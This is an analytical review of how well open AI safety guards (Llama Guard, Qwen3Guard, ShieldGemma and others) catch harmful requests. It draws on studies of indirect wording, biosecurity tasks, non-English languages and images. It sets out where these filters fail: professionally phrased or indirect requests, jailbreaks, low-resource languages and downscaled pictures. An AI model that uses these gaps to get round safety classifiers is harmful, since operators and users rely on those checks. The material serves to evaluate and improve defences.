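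Each of Karne's 647 harmful requests comes in versions that state the same aim more or less openly, so the effect of wording can be tested separately from aim. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% and 40%, respectively. Many of the blunt versions were new text, so guards can flag requests they haven't seen before, at least when the request is openly harmful and on a familiar subject.

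A further experiment suggests that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's internal activations for blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the activations while the guard read indirect requests. Although the text was unchanged, the guard flagged 100% of the indirect requests that a chat model had been willing to answer, up from 26%. Adding a difference calculated only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect.

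More varied training data can correct much of this. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful and harmless requests at several levels of bluntness, its recall on the requests the chat model would answer rose from 24% to 89%.

### Young's test of ten guards

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guards on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, mostly requests in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but judged only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

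Accuracy exaggerates some of the gaps between the two sets because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts. The study's totals imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts (38% harmless), while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless (7%). A guard that allowed everything would catch no harmful prompts in either set, but its accuracy would be 32 points lower on the new set (7%) than on the public one (38%).

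(The study's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. The totals fit if the test left out 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections.)

Recall is a fairer basis for comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published figures allow an estimate. Qwen3Guard judged 91.2% of all the harmless prompts correctly. If that rate was the same in both sets, it got about 456 of the 500 public harmless prompts right and 9 of the 10 new ones. Its overall accuracy means that it judged 1,183 public prompts and 49 new ones correctly, so

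$$\text{Recall}_{\text{public}} = \frac{1{,}183 - 456}{800} \approx 91\% \qquad \text{Recall}_{\text{new}} = \frac{49 - 9}{135} \approx 30\%$$

Llama Guard 3 8B judged 97.3% of the harmless prompts correctly, or about 486 of the 500 and all 10 of the new ones. It got 664 public prompts and 36 new ones right in total:

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{public}} = \frac{664 - 486}{800} \approx 22\% \qquad \text{Recall}_{\text{new}} = \frac{36 - 10}{135} \approx 19\%$$

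Its 26-point accuracy gap therefore shrinks to about 3 points in recall, while Qwen3Guard's gap remains. The table shows the same calculation for the nine guards for which Young gives both accuracy figures. Gaps are calculated before rounding.

| Guard | Harmless prompts judged correctly (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
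| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91 | 57 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| WildGuard | 92 | 46 | 84 | 38 | 46 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88 | 38 | 83 | 44 | 39 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 90 | 41 | 49 | 19 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94 | 39 | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64 | 10 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 96 | 28 | 34 | 25 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97 | 26 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66 | 7 | 50 | 49 | 2 |

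The assumption about harmless prompts makes little difference because the new set contains only ten of them. Even if Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged all ten, its recall on the new harmful prompts would be 36%.

A small gap between a guard's performance on public benchmark prompts and on new ones is a poor reason to choose it, since a guard that is equally unreliable on both also has a small gap. Young suggests on this basis that Granite Guardian 3.2 or Llama Guard 3 1B may suit real products better. Llama Guard 3 1B caught half of the new harmful prompts but misjudged 36% of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught slightly fewer harmful prompts (44%) but misjudged only 12% of the harmless ones.

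Llama Guard 3 8B's recall on the public prompts is low partly because about 700 of the 800 harmful ones come from collections of jailbreaks. Meta's policy lists types of harm and has no category for jailbreak attempts, so the guard may treat a jailbreak as safe when it contains no clearly harmful request. In Fomin's tests, a version of Llama Guard detected 97.4% of ordinary harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

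### How much weight the 145 prompts can bear

The new set is small, but chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. It caught about 40 of 135 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its recall of roughly 23% to 38%. Results for individual types of request are much less certain. Young reports that guards erred on 96.8% of the requests with a business setting, but there were only 28 of these, and several other groups had ten each. Young also wrote the prompts and acknowledges that they may be biased towards types of request expected to get past the guards.

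Some of the labels are debatable. One prompt in a group labelled harmful asks which household chemicals people should never mix, a question most operators would want a chatbot to answer. In another, a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family. A shop may want to refuse, but that is no reason for a general safety guard to flag the request. The experts who labelled the prompts agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but their definition of harm may differ from a guard's policy.

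The two groups that contain these examples have 20 prompts between them. If Qwen3Guard missed all 20, it caught about 40 of the remaining 115, or 35%. The larger groups also contain debatable prompts, including one that asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Recall on requests that most people would call harmful may therefore be higher than 35%, but it would be near 91% only if many of the labels were wrong.

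Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, so the test can't separate the effect of novelty from that of style. Karne's results make wording the more likely main cause, since the guards readily flagged unfamiliar text when it was blunt. A cleaner test of memorisation would compare public prompts with new ones in the same style.

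The size of the drop matters more to an operator than its cause. People with harmful aims can also phrase their requests professionally, and even the best-performing guards in this test missed more than half of such requests.

### Templates and unreadable answers

Young also tested whether the instructions around a prompt affect the result. Each of five guards classified all 1,445 prompts with seven templates, including its own.

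| Guard | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma did worst with a short generic template and best with one designed for a different guard. A careless choice of template could therefore make ShieldGemma look far better or worse than a rival.

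Young takes Qwen3Guard's stability across the seven templates as a sign that it understands harm. A simpler explanation is that its software may have replaced or ignored the instructions it received, which would have made the seven templates nearly the same test. Some guards' software does this: HiveTraceGuard-Pro's, for example, silently drops any system message the operator supplies.

Two of the ten guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Young found this in 13.6% of Nemotron Safety Guard's outputs and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2's. In one case, a user asked for a customer-service role-play and the Nemotron guard began handling the customer's return. In other cases, the guards wrote harmful text. Young identified these cases by automatically searching for long conversational outputs, and checked only a sample by hand.

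Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful content. In most products, however, only software reads the guard's output, so the user would never see that text. The practical effect depends on whether the product lets a message through when it can't find a verdict, which amounts to a miss, or blocks it, which amounts to a flag.

The way a study counts unreadable outputs could greatly change Granite Guardian 3.2's results. Young reports that the guard judged 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and explicitly allowed only 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so apparently had no readable verdict, and the study counted them as errors. A product that blocked every message without a readable verdict would have stopped about 87% of the harmful prompts, but would also have blocked more harmless ones. Better instructions might have prevented many of the unreadable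 outputs.

### Biology research

Some requests are hard to judge because recognising the danger requires specialist knowledge. LatchBio tested six guards on 73 tasks from a benchmark that *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes in full. Fourteen subject experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine research and 46 hide a hazard inside a realistic research scenario. LatchBio put any data files directly in the text, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict.

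| Guard | Concerning tasks flagged (of 33) | Routine tasks refused (of 40) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 51% |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12%) | 52% |
| *Accepting everything* | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| *Flagging everything* | 33 (100%) | 40 (100%) | 45% |

The overall scores are calculated from the two error rates. LatchBio's blog post gives Nemotron's as roughly 28%, which can't be right if the guard caught 9% of the concerning tasks and accepted 88% of the routine ones. It gives Shieldstral's score at its worst threshold as 0%, but even a guard that flagged every task would score 45%. These mistakes don't affect the main finding, but they are a reason to rely on the counts rather than the overall scores.

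Llama Guard 4 was the only guard in the table to do better than accepting everything, and only by three tasks. It flagged concerning tasks more often than routine ones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 15 if the guard couldn't tell the two apart. gpt-oss-safeguard flagged routine tasks slightly more often than concerning ones. Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the 40 routine tasks, and WildGuard refused 11.

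The categories the guards assigned suggest that some correct verdicts were accidental. Across all runs, Llama Guard 4 assigned its category for indiscriminate weapons 34 times to routine research and 3 times to concerning tasks. It mostly flagged the concerning tasks as abuse of a code interpreter, which LatchBio attributes to the scripts and data files in the text. If so, the guard might have caught fewer of these requests without the files. Qwen3Guard labelled a project to control malaria through mosquito genetics as sexual content.

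Among routine tasks, the guards were most likely to refuse those that named a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six guards refused a malaria project and a study of a virus that causes meningitis, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. This looks like the reliance on telltale words that Tasawong and colleagues found, though LatchBio didn't test it by changing the names.

LatchBio also examined gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning. The reasoning cited the supplied policy in at least 72% of runs, but the guard judged the request legitimate in 84% of the runs on concerning tasks. Its reasoning was longer when it flagged a request, both correctly on concerning tasks (a median of 343 words, against 141 when it did not flag them) and wrongly on routine ones (321, against 202). Longer reasoning therefore shows only that the guard was more likely to flag the request.

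LatchBio tried every threshold for Shieldstral and found that none did better than accepting every task. Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41, meaning that a randomly chosen concerning task scored higher than a randomly chosen routine one only 41% of the time. Concerning tasks averaged 0.005 and routine ones 0.072.

LatchBio describes this ranking as backwards, but the data support a weaker conclusion, that Shieldstral did no better than chance. With 33 and 40 tasks, a guard that scored them at random would get a result at least as far from 0.5 about one time in five.

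Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard were also the only guards given a policy written for biosecurity, while the other four used their own categories. Even with a written policy describing what to look for, a guard still needs the biological knowledge to recognize it.

When a task included long stretches of genetic data, WildGuard sometimes repeated the same phrase or produced strings of letters instead of a verdict. Operators who screen scientific or other technical data should check for such failures before they measure accuracy.

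LatchBio has a stake in the results and doesn't explain how it chose the 73 tasks from the 107 available. However, experts wrote the tasks, and the failures are too frequent for a few unfairly chosen tasks to explain.

The title of LatchBio's post, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, is broader than its evidence. The company tested requests that concealed the hazard, not ones that openly asked for help with a weapon, and it ran the guards only on the requests, not on the answers. Larger commercial systems also perform poorly on these tasks. In the full benchmark, almost every tested combination of AI model and software refused routine tasks more often than concerning ones.

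## Performance in languages other than English

The guards in LatchBio's test could interpret the requests but lacked the biology knowledge to classify them correctly. In many languages, guards can't reliably interpret requests, so they may miss even openly harmful ones.

If a guard does well in English but scores low in other languages, it needs more training data in those languages. If it does about equally badly in every language, including English, the cause is more likely to be its policy or its threshold, and translated training data may not help much.

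### How accuracy is lost

Guards are trained mostly on English examples, and the training data of the language models they are built on contained very little text in some languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili but only 5 megabytes of Wolof in MADLAD, a large collection of web text. A guard can miss harm in unfamiliar text or flag nearly all of it.

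Translated tests can hide or exaggerate the problem. They carry over the English idea of harm, so they miss dangers that depend on local circumstances. For example, harmless-sounding advice to contact an embassy could expose a political refugee to persecution, according to *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post. Translation software also makes mistakes. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used an automatic checker to rate conversations translated with Google Translate. The Swahili translations averaged 97 out of 100, but those in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, averaged 0.4, so the researchers dropped Tumbuka. If a translation garbles a threat, a guard that reasonably lets it through is still marked as missing it.

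People also mix languages and scripts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) distinguishes six ways of writing Bangla, including in Latin letters, in dialect and in sentences that switch between Bangla and English. The paper's own guard caught 88.5% of the unsafe requests in a test of 354 prompts. Its main weakness was blocking harmless prompts written in dialect or with irregular spelling.

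Guards that take a written policy have the added difficulty of either applying English rules to text in another language or working from a translated policy.

### The 2024 study of multilingual toxicity

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested four guards on seven datasets in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. Three of the datasets existed only in English, so the researchers translated them into eight other languages with Google Translate. On the Aegis prompts, MD-Judge's F1 fell from 84.6 in English to 35.3 in the other languages, while Llama Guard 3's fell only from 68.8 to 63.7. MD-Judge's drop is consistent with its results on GuardBench, where it ranked low overall even though its English scores were among the best.

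The table shows the F1 of NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive guard. The languages are grouped by how much web text exists in them.

| Dataset | English | Chinese, German, Russian | Arabic, Korean, Indonesian | Bengali, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 69.3 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 52.2 |
| ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 | 45.0 | 23.1 |

Translation software also tends to be worse in languages with little available text, so some of this decline may come from translation errors in the test rather than from the guard.

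On another dataset, XSafety, the same guard scored higher outside English (73.1) than in English (67.6). XSafety contains only harmful prompts, so flagging everything in an unfamiliar language raises the score. The guard wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in Bengali and Swahili, so its higher score isn't evidence that it detects harmful prompts better outside English.

Yang and colleagues also tested prompts that switch between languages and concluded that switching makes guards much less accurate. Their figures support this only in comparison with English prompts. MD-Judge's F1 was 92.3 on English prompts, 37.1 on prompts in a single non-English language and 49.6 on mixed prompts. The other three guards scored about the same on mixed prompts as on prompts in a single non-English language, or slightly better. Mixing languages therefore added little difficulty of its own, perhaps because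 the mixed prompts contained some English words.

### Which guards lose accuracy outside English

Three newer comparisons, all by developers of competing guards, cover more guards or many more prompts. The table shows F1 scores from *OpenGuardrails* on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and labelled in 38 languages.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Arabic | Average |
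|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 78.1 | 34.9 | 21.1 | 42.7 |
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.3 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 85.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.0 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 80.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
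| OpenGuardrails | 90.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 have similar averages for opposite reasons. WildGuard is excellent in English and nearly useless in Arabic, while Llama Guard 3 misses about as much in English as anywhere else. If every item in RTP-LX is harmful, no flag can be wrong, so precision is 100% and recall follows from F1:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{F1}{2 - F1}$$

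By this formula, WildGuard's recall falls from 89% in English to 9% in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard's falls from 85% to 79% and Llama Guard 3's from 33% to 30%. Much of what Llama Guard 3 misses is probably offensive language that Meta's policy doesn't cover.

OpenGuardrails may not have measured its competitors' scores itself. Its WildGuardTest scores for Llama Guard 4 match the Qwen Team's to the decimal, which suggests that it copied them. If so, the table would come largely from the Qwen Team, which developed one of the best guards in it. However, NVIDIA's English and Arabic scores on RTP-LX for Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard differ from the table's by at most 2.4 points, which supports the table.

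OpenGuardrails' results for its own guard are harder to accept. The guard scores 8.5 points higher in Arabic than in English, but the test prompts are all toxic, so a guard that flagged most Arabic text would also score well.

A guard can also have both problems. OpenGuardrails reports that Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic on a set of AI answers, and NVIDIA found almost the same figures. Llama Guard 4's low but even scores on toxic prompts therefore don't show that it handles all languages equally well.

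NVIDIA's results come from *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Nemotron Safety Guard v3. The table gives F1 scores on the requests in NVIDIA's own test set.

| Guard | English | German | Arabic | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 (English training) | 86.3 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
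| PolyGuard | 86.3 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (reasoning off) | 85.2 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.4 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 68.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.5 |

Four of these guards score within 1.3 points of each other in English but are spread over nearly 38 points in Thai. An operator in Thailand could not see this difference on an English leaderboard.

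The test set favours two of the guards, Nemotron v2 and PolyGuard. NVIDIA adapted some English items to other cultures and kept an adapted item only if a majority of four models, including these two, gave it the original label. This tended to remove items that the two guards got wrong, which may explain why PolyGuard scored 88.8 on the culturally specific requests in English but 98.3 on the French ones.

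The much larger apparent losses in NVIDIA's XSafety results shouldn't count as evidence of how language affects accuracy, because the languages evidently didn't get the same test. The published recall and F1 figures imply that only the English set included harmless prompts. PolyGuard, for example, caught 80% of the harmful prompts in English but only 44% in German, a language in which it did well elsewhere.

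### What multilingual training adds

Joshi and colleagues provide good evidence that a lack of training data causes much of the loss. Nemotron v2 and v3 started from the same underlying model. Averaged over eight benchmarks in up to nine languages, v2 scored 64.2 and a version with machine-translated training data scored 81.7. Adapting examples to local cultures before translating them raised the average only to 82.8 and slightly lowered the score on RTP-LX.

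A guard doesn't need training in every language it screens. Trained only on English and Hindi, NVIDIA's guard averaged an F1 of 79.1 on requests in 17 languages. Adding Arabic and Japanese to the training data raised the average to 84.3, and adding another eight languages raised it by only one point. Most of the 17 are widely written languages, though, so the result may not hold for languages such as Wolof or Tumbuka.

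*IndicGuard* (2026) reports results for guards trained separately in each language. F1 on requests was 86.4 in English and between 83.6 and 85.1 in ten South Asian languages, including Tamil and Marathi. The developers tested their own models, but the results suggest that training a guard in a language removes most of the gap with English.

### SEALGuard's 80,601 unsafe prompts

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) tested guards on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 58.8% of the English prompts and 49.6% of those in the other languages. The catch rate of OpenAI's hosted moderation service fell much further, from 59.7% to 29.4%.

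Llama Guard 3 1B caught about 45% in both cases, probably because it was guessing rather than because it works equally well in every language. On the full test, which adds harmless prompts and jailbreaks, only 36% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, the same as the share of unsafe prompts in the data. It must therefore have flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts too.

Shan and Yang also report that Llama Guard 3 8B's catch rate is 18 percentage points lower for multilingual jailbreaks than for ordinary English requests. The jailbreaks differ in language and also include an attack, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to language.

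The prompts were translated from English datasets with Google Translate, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) notes that nobody checked the translations. The unsafe prompts are BeaverTails questions without their answers, so some may be harmless by themselves, which could explain part of Llama Guard's low English score.

SEALGuard itself caught 97% of the unsafe prompts and jailbreaks, with a precision of 99%. However, it was trained on other items from the same collection, in which every harmless prompt came from a single dataset, Alpaca. It could score well just by recognising Alpaca prompts, the shortcut that Fomin found, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle real messages.

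### Tests that native speakers wrote or checked

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese, with an English version of every item. Tasawong also led the study of telltale words. Two co-authors work at Google, which makes ShieldGemma.

The benchmark has three parts. For the first, annotators corrected machine translations of 600 items from English safety datasets. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local subjects, such as festivals and public figures. The third consists of requests for content that encourages people to break local taboos or misleads them about those taboos. Four annotators labelled each item in the third part, and items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive".

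The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for prompts, with English first and the average of the local languages second. AUPRC summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random ranking scores roughly the percentage of items that are harmful.

| Guard | Translated general items | Prompts by native speakers | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
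| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 / 90.6 | 96.3 / 95.3 | 55.0 / 45.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 92.2 / 85.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 53.8 / 41.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 / 83.2 | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 |

Across all the models tested, scores for prompts were on average 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Local names and places had little effect on scores when a prompt's intent was clear, since most guards in the table did better on the native speakers' prompts than on the translated items.

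The guards scored far lower on the taboo items, even in English. Part of that drop comes from how the scores were calculated. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones and so lowered the score that a random ranking would get. For answers, they counted sensitive items as harmful, which raises that score, yet the guards' average still fell by 21 points. The guards therefore do seem to lack local knowledge. But annotators also disagreed on some questions, such as whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

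Telling a model to consider local norms helps only if the model has learned them. This instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a general model trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on taboo prompts in local languages. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3's by 2.7.

Llama Guard 3 ranks prompts as well as Qwen3Guard in this test, but it does far worse in most comparisons that use a fixed threshold. Its F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, so an operator could catch some of the harmful prompts it misses in every language by lowering the threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help a guard like WildGuard in Arabic if it can't understand the text.

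RabakBench covers Singapore, where people write in Singlish, a local form of English, and in other languages. *Lost in Localization* (2025) describes this set of about 5,300 items and how people checked it. On Singlish, Amazon's hosted Bedrock guardrail had an F1 of 71 for hateful content but 30 for insults and 27 for self-harm. Bedrock isn't a released guard, and these figures have no standard English baseline, so they don't measure how much Singlish reduces accuracy. Tasawong and colleagues note that the prompts came from online forums and mostly read like messages between people rather than messages to a chatbot.

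### African languages

Azime and colleagues tested guards in ten African languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Grok 3, a general-purpose model, wrote pairs of safe and unsafe prompts about the same local situation. For example, one Swahili prompt asks how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and another asks for a phishing email that impersonates the UN refugee agency's office there. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected the machine translations.

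Nearly half of the guards scored a weighted F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages. This measure averages the F1 for safe and unsafe prompts, so a coin toss would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guards mostly flagged harmless ones. The three annotators for each language agreed almost perfectly and the best general-purpose models did well, so disagreement about the labels can't explain the poor results. A 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages scored 90.6.

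Some of the failures may have occurred because the researchers gave every guard generic instructions to answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" instead of using its own format. In Young's tests, ShieldGemma's accuracy varied by 21 points between templates. The researchers also trained a competing guard on their data. Their comparison between English and African-language versions of the same prompts is more reliable, since both used the same instructions. The guards that recognised harm best often declined the most outside English, as WildGuard did on RTP-LX.

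An unsafe request that a guard misses does less damage if the main model can't answer it properly. Azime and colleagues found that several general models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because their replies in African languages were incoherent or incomplete. This protection will disappear as models improve in these languages, and a guard that hasn't kept up will then miss unsafe requests that get useful answers.

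### The language of the policy

UbuntuGuard separates the language of the conversation from the language of the policy. First, 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, wrote questions meant to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Abdullahi and colleagues translated everything into ten African languages and kept 2,307 items that passed the automatic quality check. The table shows F1 scores.

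| Model | Both in English | African conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
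| Llama 3.3 70B (general model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

If half of the conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. PolyGuard scores around 60 in every language, so it is another guard that does equally badly in all of them. Its fixed policy doesn't cover most of these rules.

Changing the conversation's language lowered gpt-oss-safeguard's score by 12 to 14 points. Translating the policy as well lowered the smaller version's score by another 7 points and the larger version's by another 30. An operator who uses it to screen messages in Hausa or Zulu should probably leave the policy in English. This advice doesn't apply to every guard, because DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard did better with the translated policy.

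The machine translations are a weak point. Before filtering, the Igbo policies averaged only 43 out of 100 in the quality check. Native speakers reviewed just 20 items in each of four languages to set the pass mark, and some flawed policies probably remained. A policy written by a fluent speaker might do better.

Mozilla.ai's study tested the same issue in Farsi. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and translated them for a total of 60 scenarios in English and Farsi. Three chat models answered them, and three guards scored every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning. Two of the guards, Glider and FlowJudge, use five-point scales. The third was GPT-5-nano, a general model instructed to check compliance, so its results are weak evidence about released guards.

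Changing only the policy's language moved Glider's score by two or more points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which chat model had written the answer. FlowJudge's score moved that much in at most 3.3% of cases, and GPT-5-nano's yes/no verdict changed in 10% to 21%. FlowJudge's stability may not be a strength, because it gave nearly everything a high score, with averages between 4.2 and 5.0 out of 5, which left its scores little room to move.

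Glider was also much stricter than the human annotator in both languages. For example, the annotator gave Gemini's English answers an average of 3.6 out of 4, while Glider gave them 2.6 under the English policy. The English policy brought Glider closer to the human scores in five of six combinations, according to the blog post's table, although the post's text says it always did. With GPT-5-nano, the English policy sometimes did worse. Under that policy, the model rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers, compared with 3 under the Farsi policy, while the annotator rejected none.

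One of the study's authors, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience with refugees, gave all the human scores. Another annotator might have scored the answers differently. The team also ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of Glider's changes may be random variation unrelated to the policy.

Some of the errors suggest that the guards had trouble understanding Farsi. Under the Farsi policy, Glider criticised an answer for terms it didn't contain, and in another case it assumed without evidence that the user was Syrian. Other criteria, such as whether a legal deadline was correct, were impossible to judge from the text in any language. In a follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, 35 conference participants compared guards with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case a search revealed a factual error that the guard without tools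 had missed.

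## Images and combinations of image and text

Many AI models accept pictures as well as text, so a user can put part or all of a harmful request in a picture, where a text-only guard will miss it. Outside tests of guards that accept pictures are scarcer than tests on text, and most come from rival developers. *Protect* (2025) compares one such developer's multimodal guard with others, but only on text. The paper gives a lack of multimodal competitors and of a standard public benchmark as the reason, although Llama Guard 4, one of the guards it tested, accepts pictures.

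### How a guard processes a picture

An encoder first divides the picture into small patches and converts them into numbers that the language model can process alongside words. Fine detail can disappear at this stage. Llama Guard 3 Vision shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, so a small symbol or line of print may become unreadable. NVIDIA resizes pictures for its Nemotron 3.5 guard to 896 × 896, which gives 16 times as many pixels. Llama Guard 4 cuts a picture into tiles of 336 × 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture.

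Some guards judge the picture alone. ShieldGemma 2, for example, takes a picture and the definition of one type of harm, and returns the probability that the picture fits the definition. Other guards judge the picture and the text together, because the two may be harmful only in combination. Meta gives the example of a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a photo of several objects. If the photo shows, say, a lamp and a handgun, whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means.

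Meta recommends screening the answer in such cases. In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 62% of harmful requests and 92% of harmful answers, and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests and 2% of harmless answers.

### What the released guards claim to cover

The table follows the developers' documentation, except for the number of LlavaGuard's categories, which comes from a comparison of datasets in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

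| Guard | Input | Declared harms | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text with one image | 13 categories, including violent crimes, hate, self-harm and sexual content | English; not for images alone; no AI-generated images |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text with one or more images | The same 13 (a 14th, code interpreter abuse, applies only to text) | English text with images; not for images alone; no AI-generated images |
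| ShieldGemma 2 | One image | Sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content | Very sensitive to the wording of the policy |
| LlavaGuard | One image | Nine categories | Developers call the coverage "foundational" |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Text with an optional image | NVIDIA's own list, including violence, sexual content and criminal planning | One image at a time |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Text with an optional image | NVIDIA's own list or a custom policy | One image at a time |

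Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that Llama Guard 4 doesn't cover AI-generated images. This is a serious limit for a product open to the public, because the operator often can't tell which uploads are AI-generated. Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on real and synthetic images and recommends it for screening the output of image generators. However, its three categories don't include hate, so a swastika on a flag would probably fall outside its policy. Llama Guard 3 Vision covers one harm specific to pictures, answers that identify a real person in a photo.

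Meta's own figures for Llama Guard 3 Vision differ widely. Its model card gives a recall of 92% on answers. Meta's later card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by NVIDIA, reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful answers in conversations with one image, 10 percentage points more than Llama Guard 3 Vision. The older guard must therefore have caught about 31%. Both guards wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers. The later test's equal weighting of categories can't explain the drop, because every category in the earlier test had an F1 of about 70 or more, which requires a recall above 50%. The later test must have been much harder, so neither figure is a safe guide to how the guard would perform in a real product.

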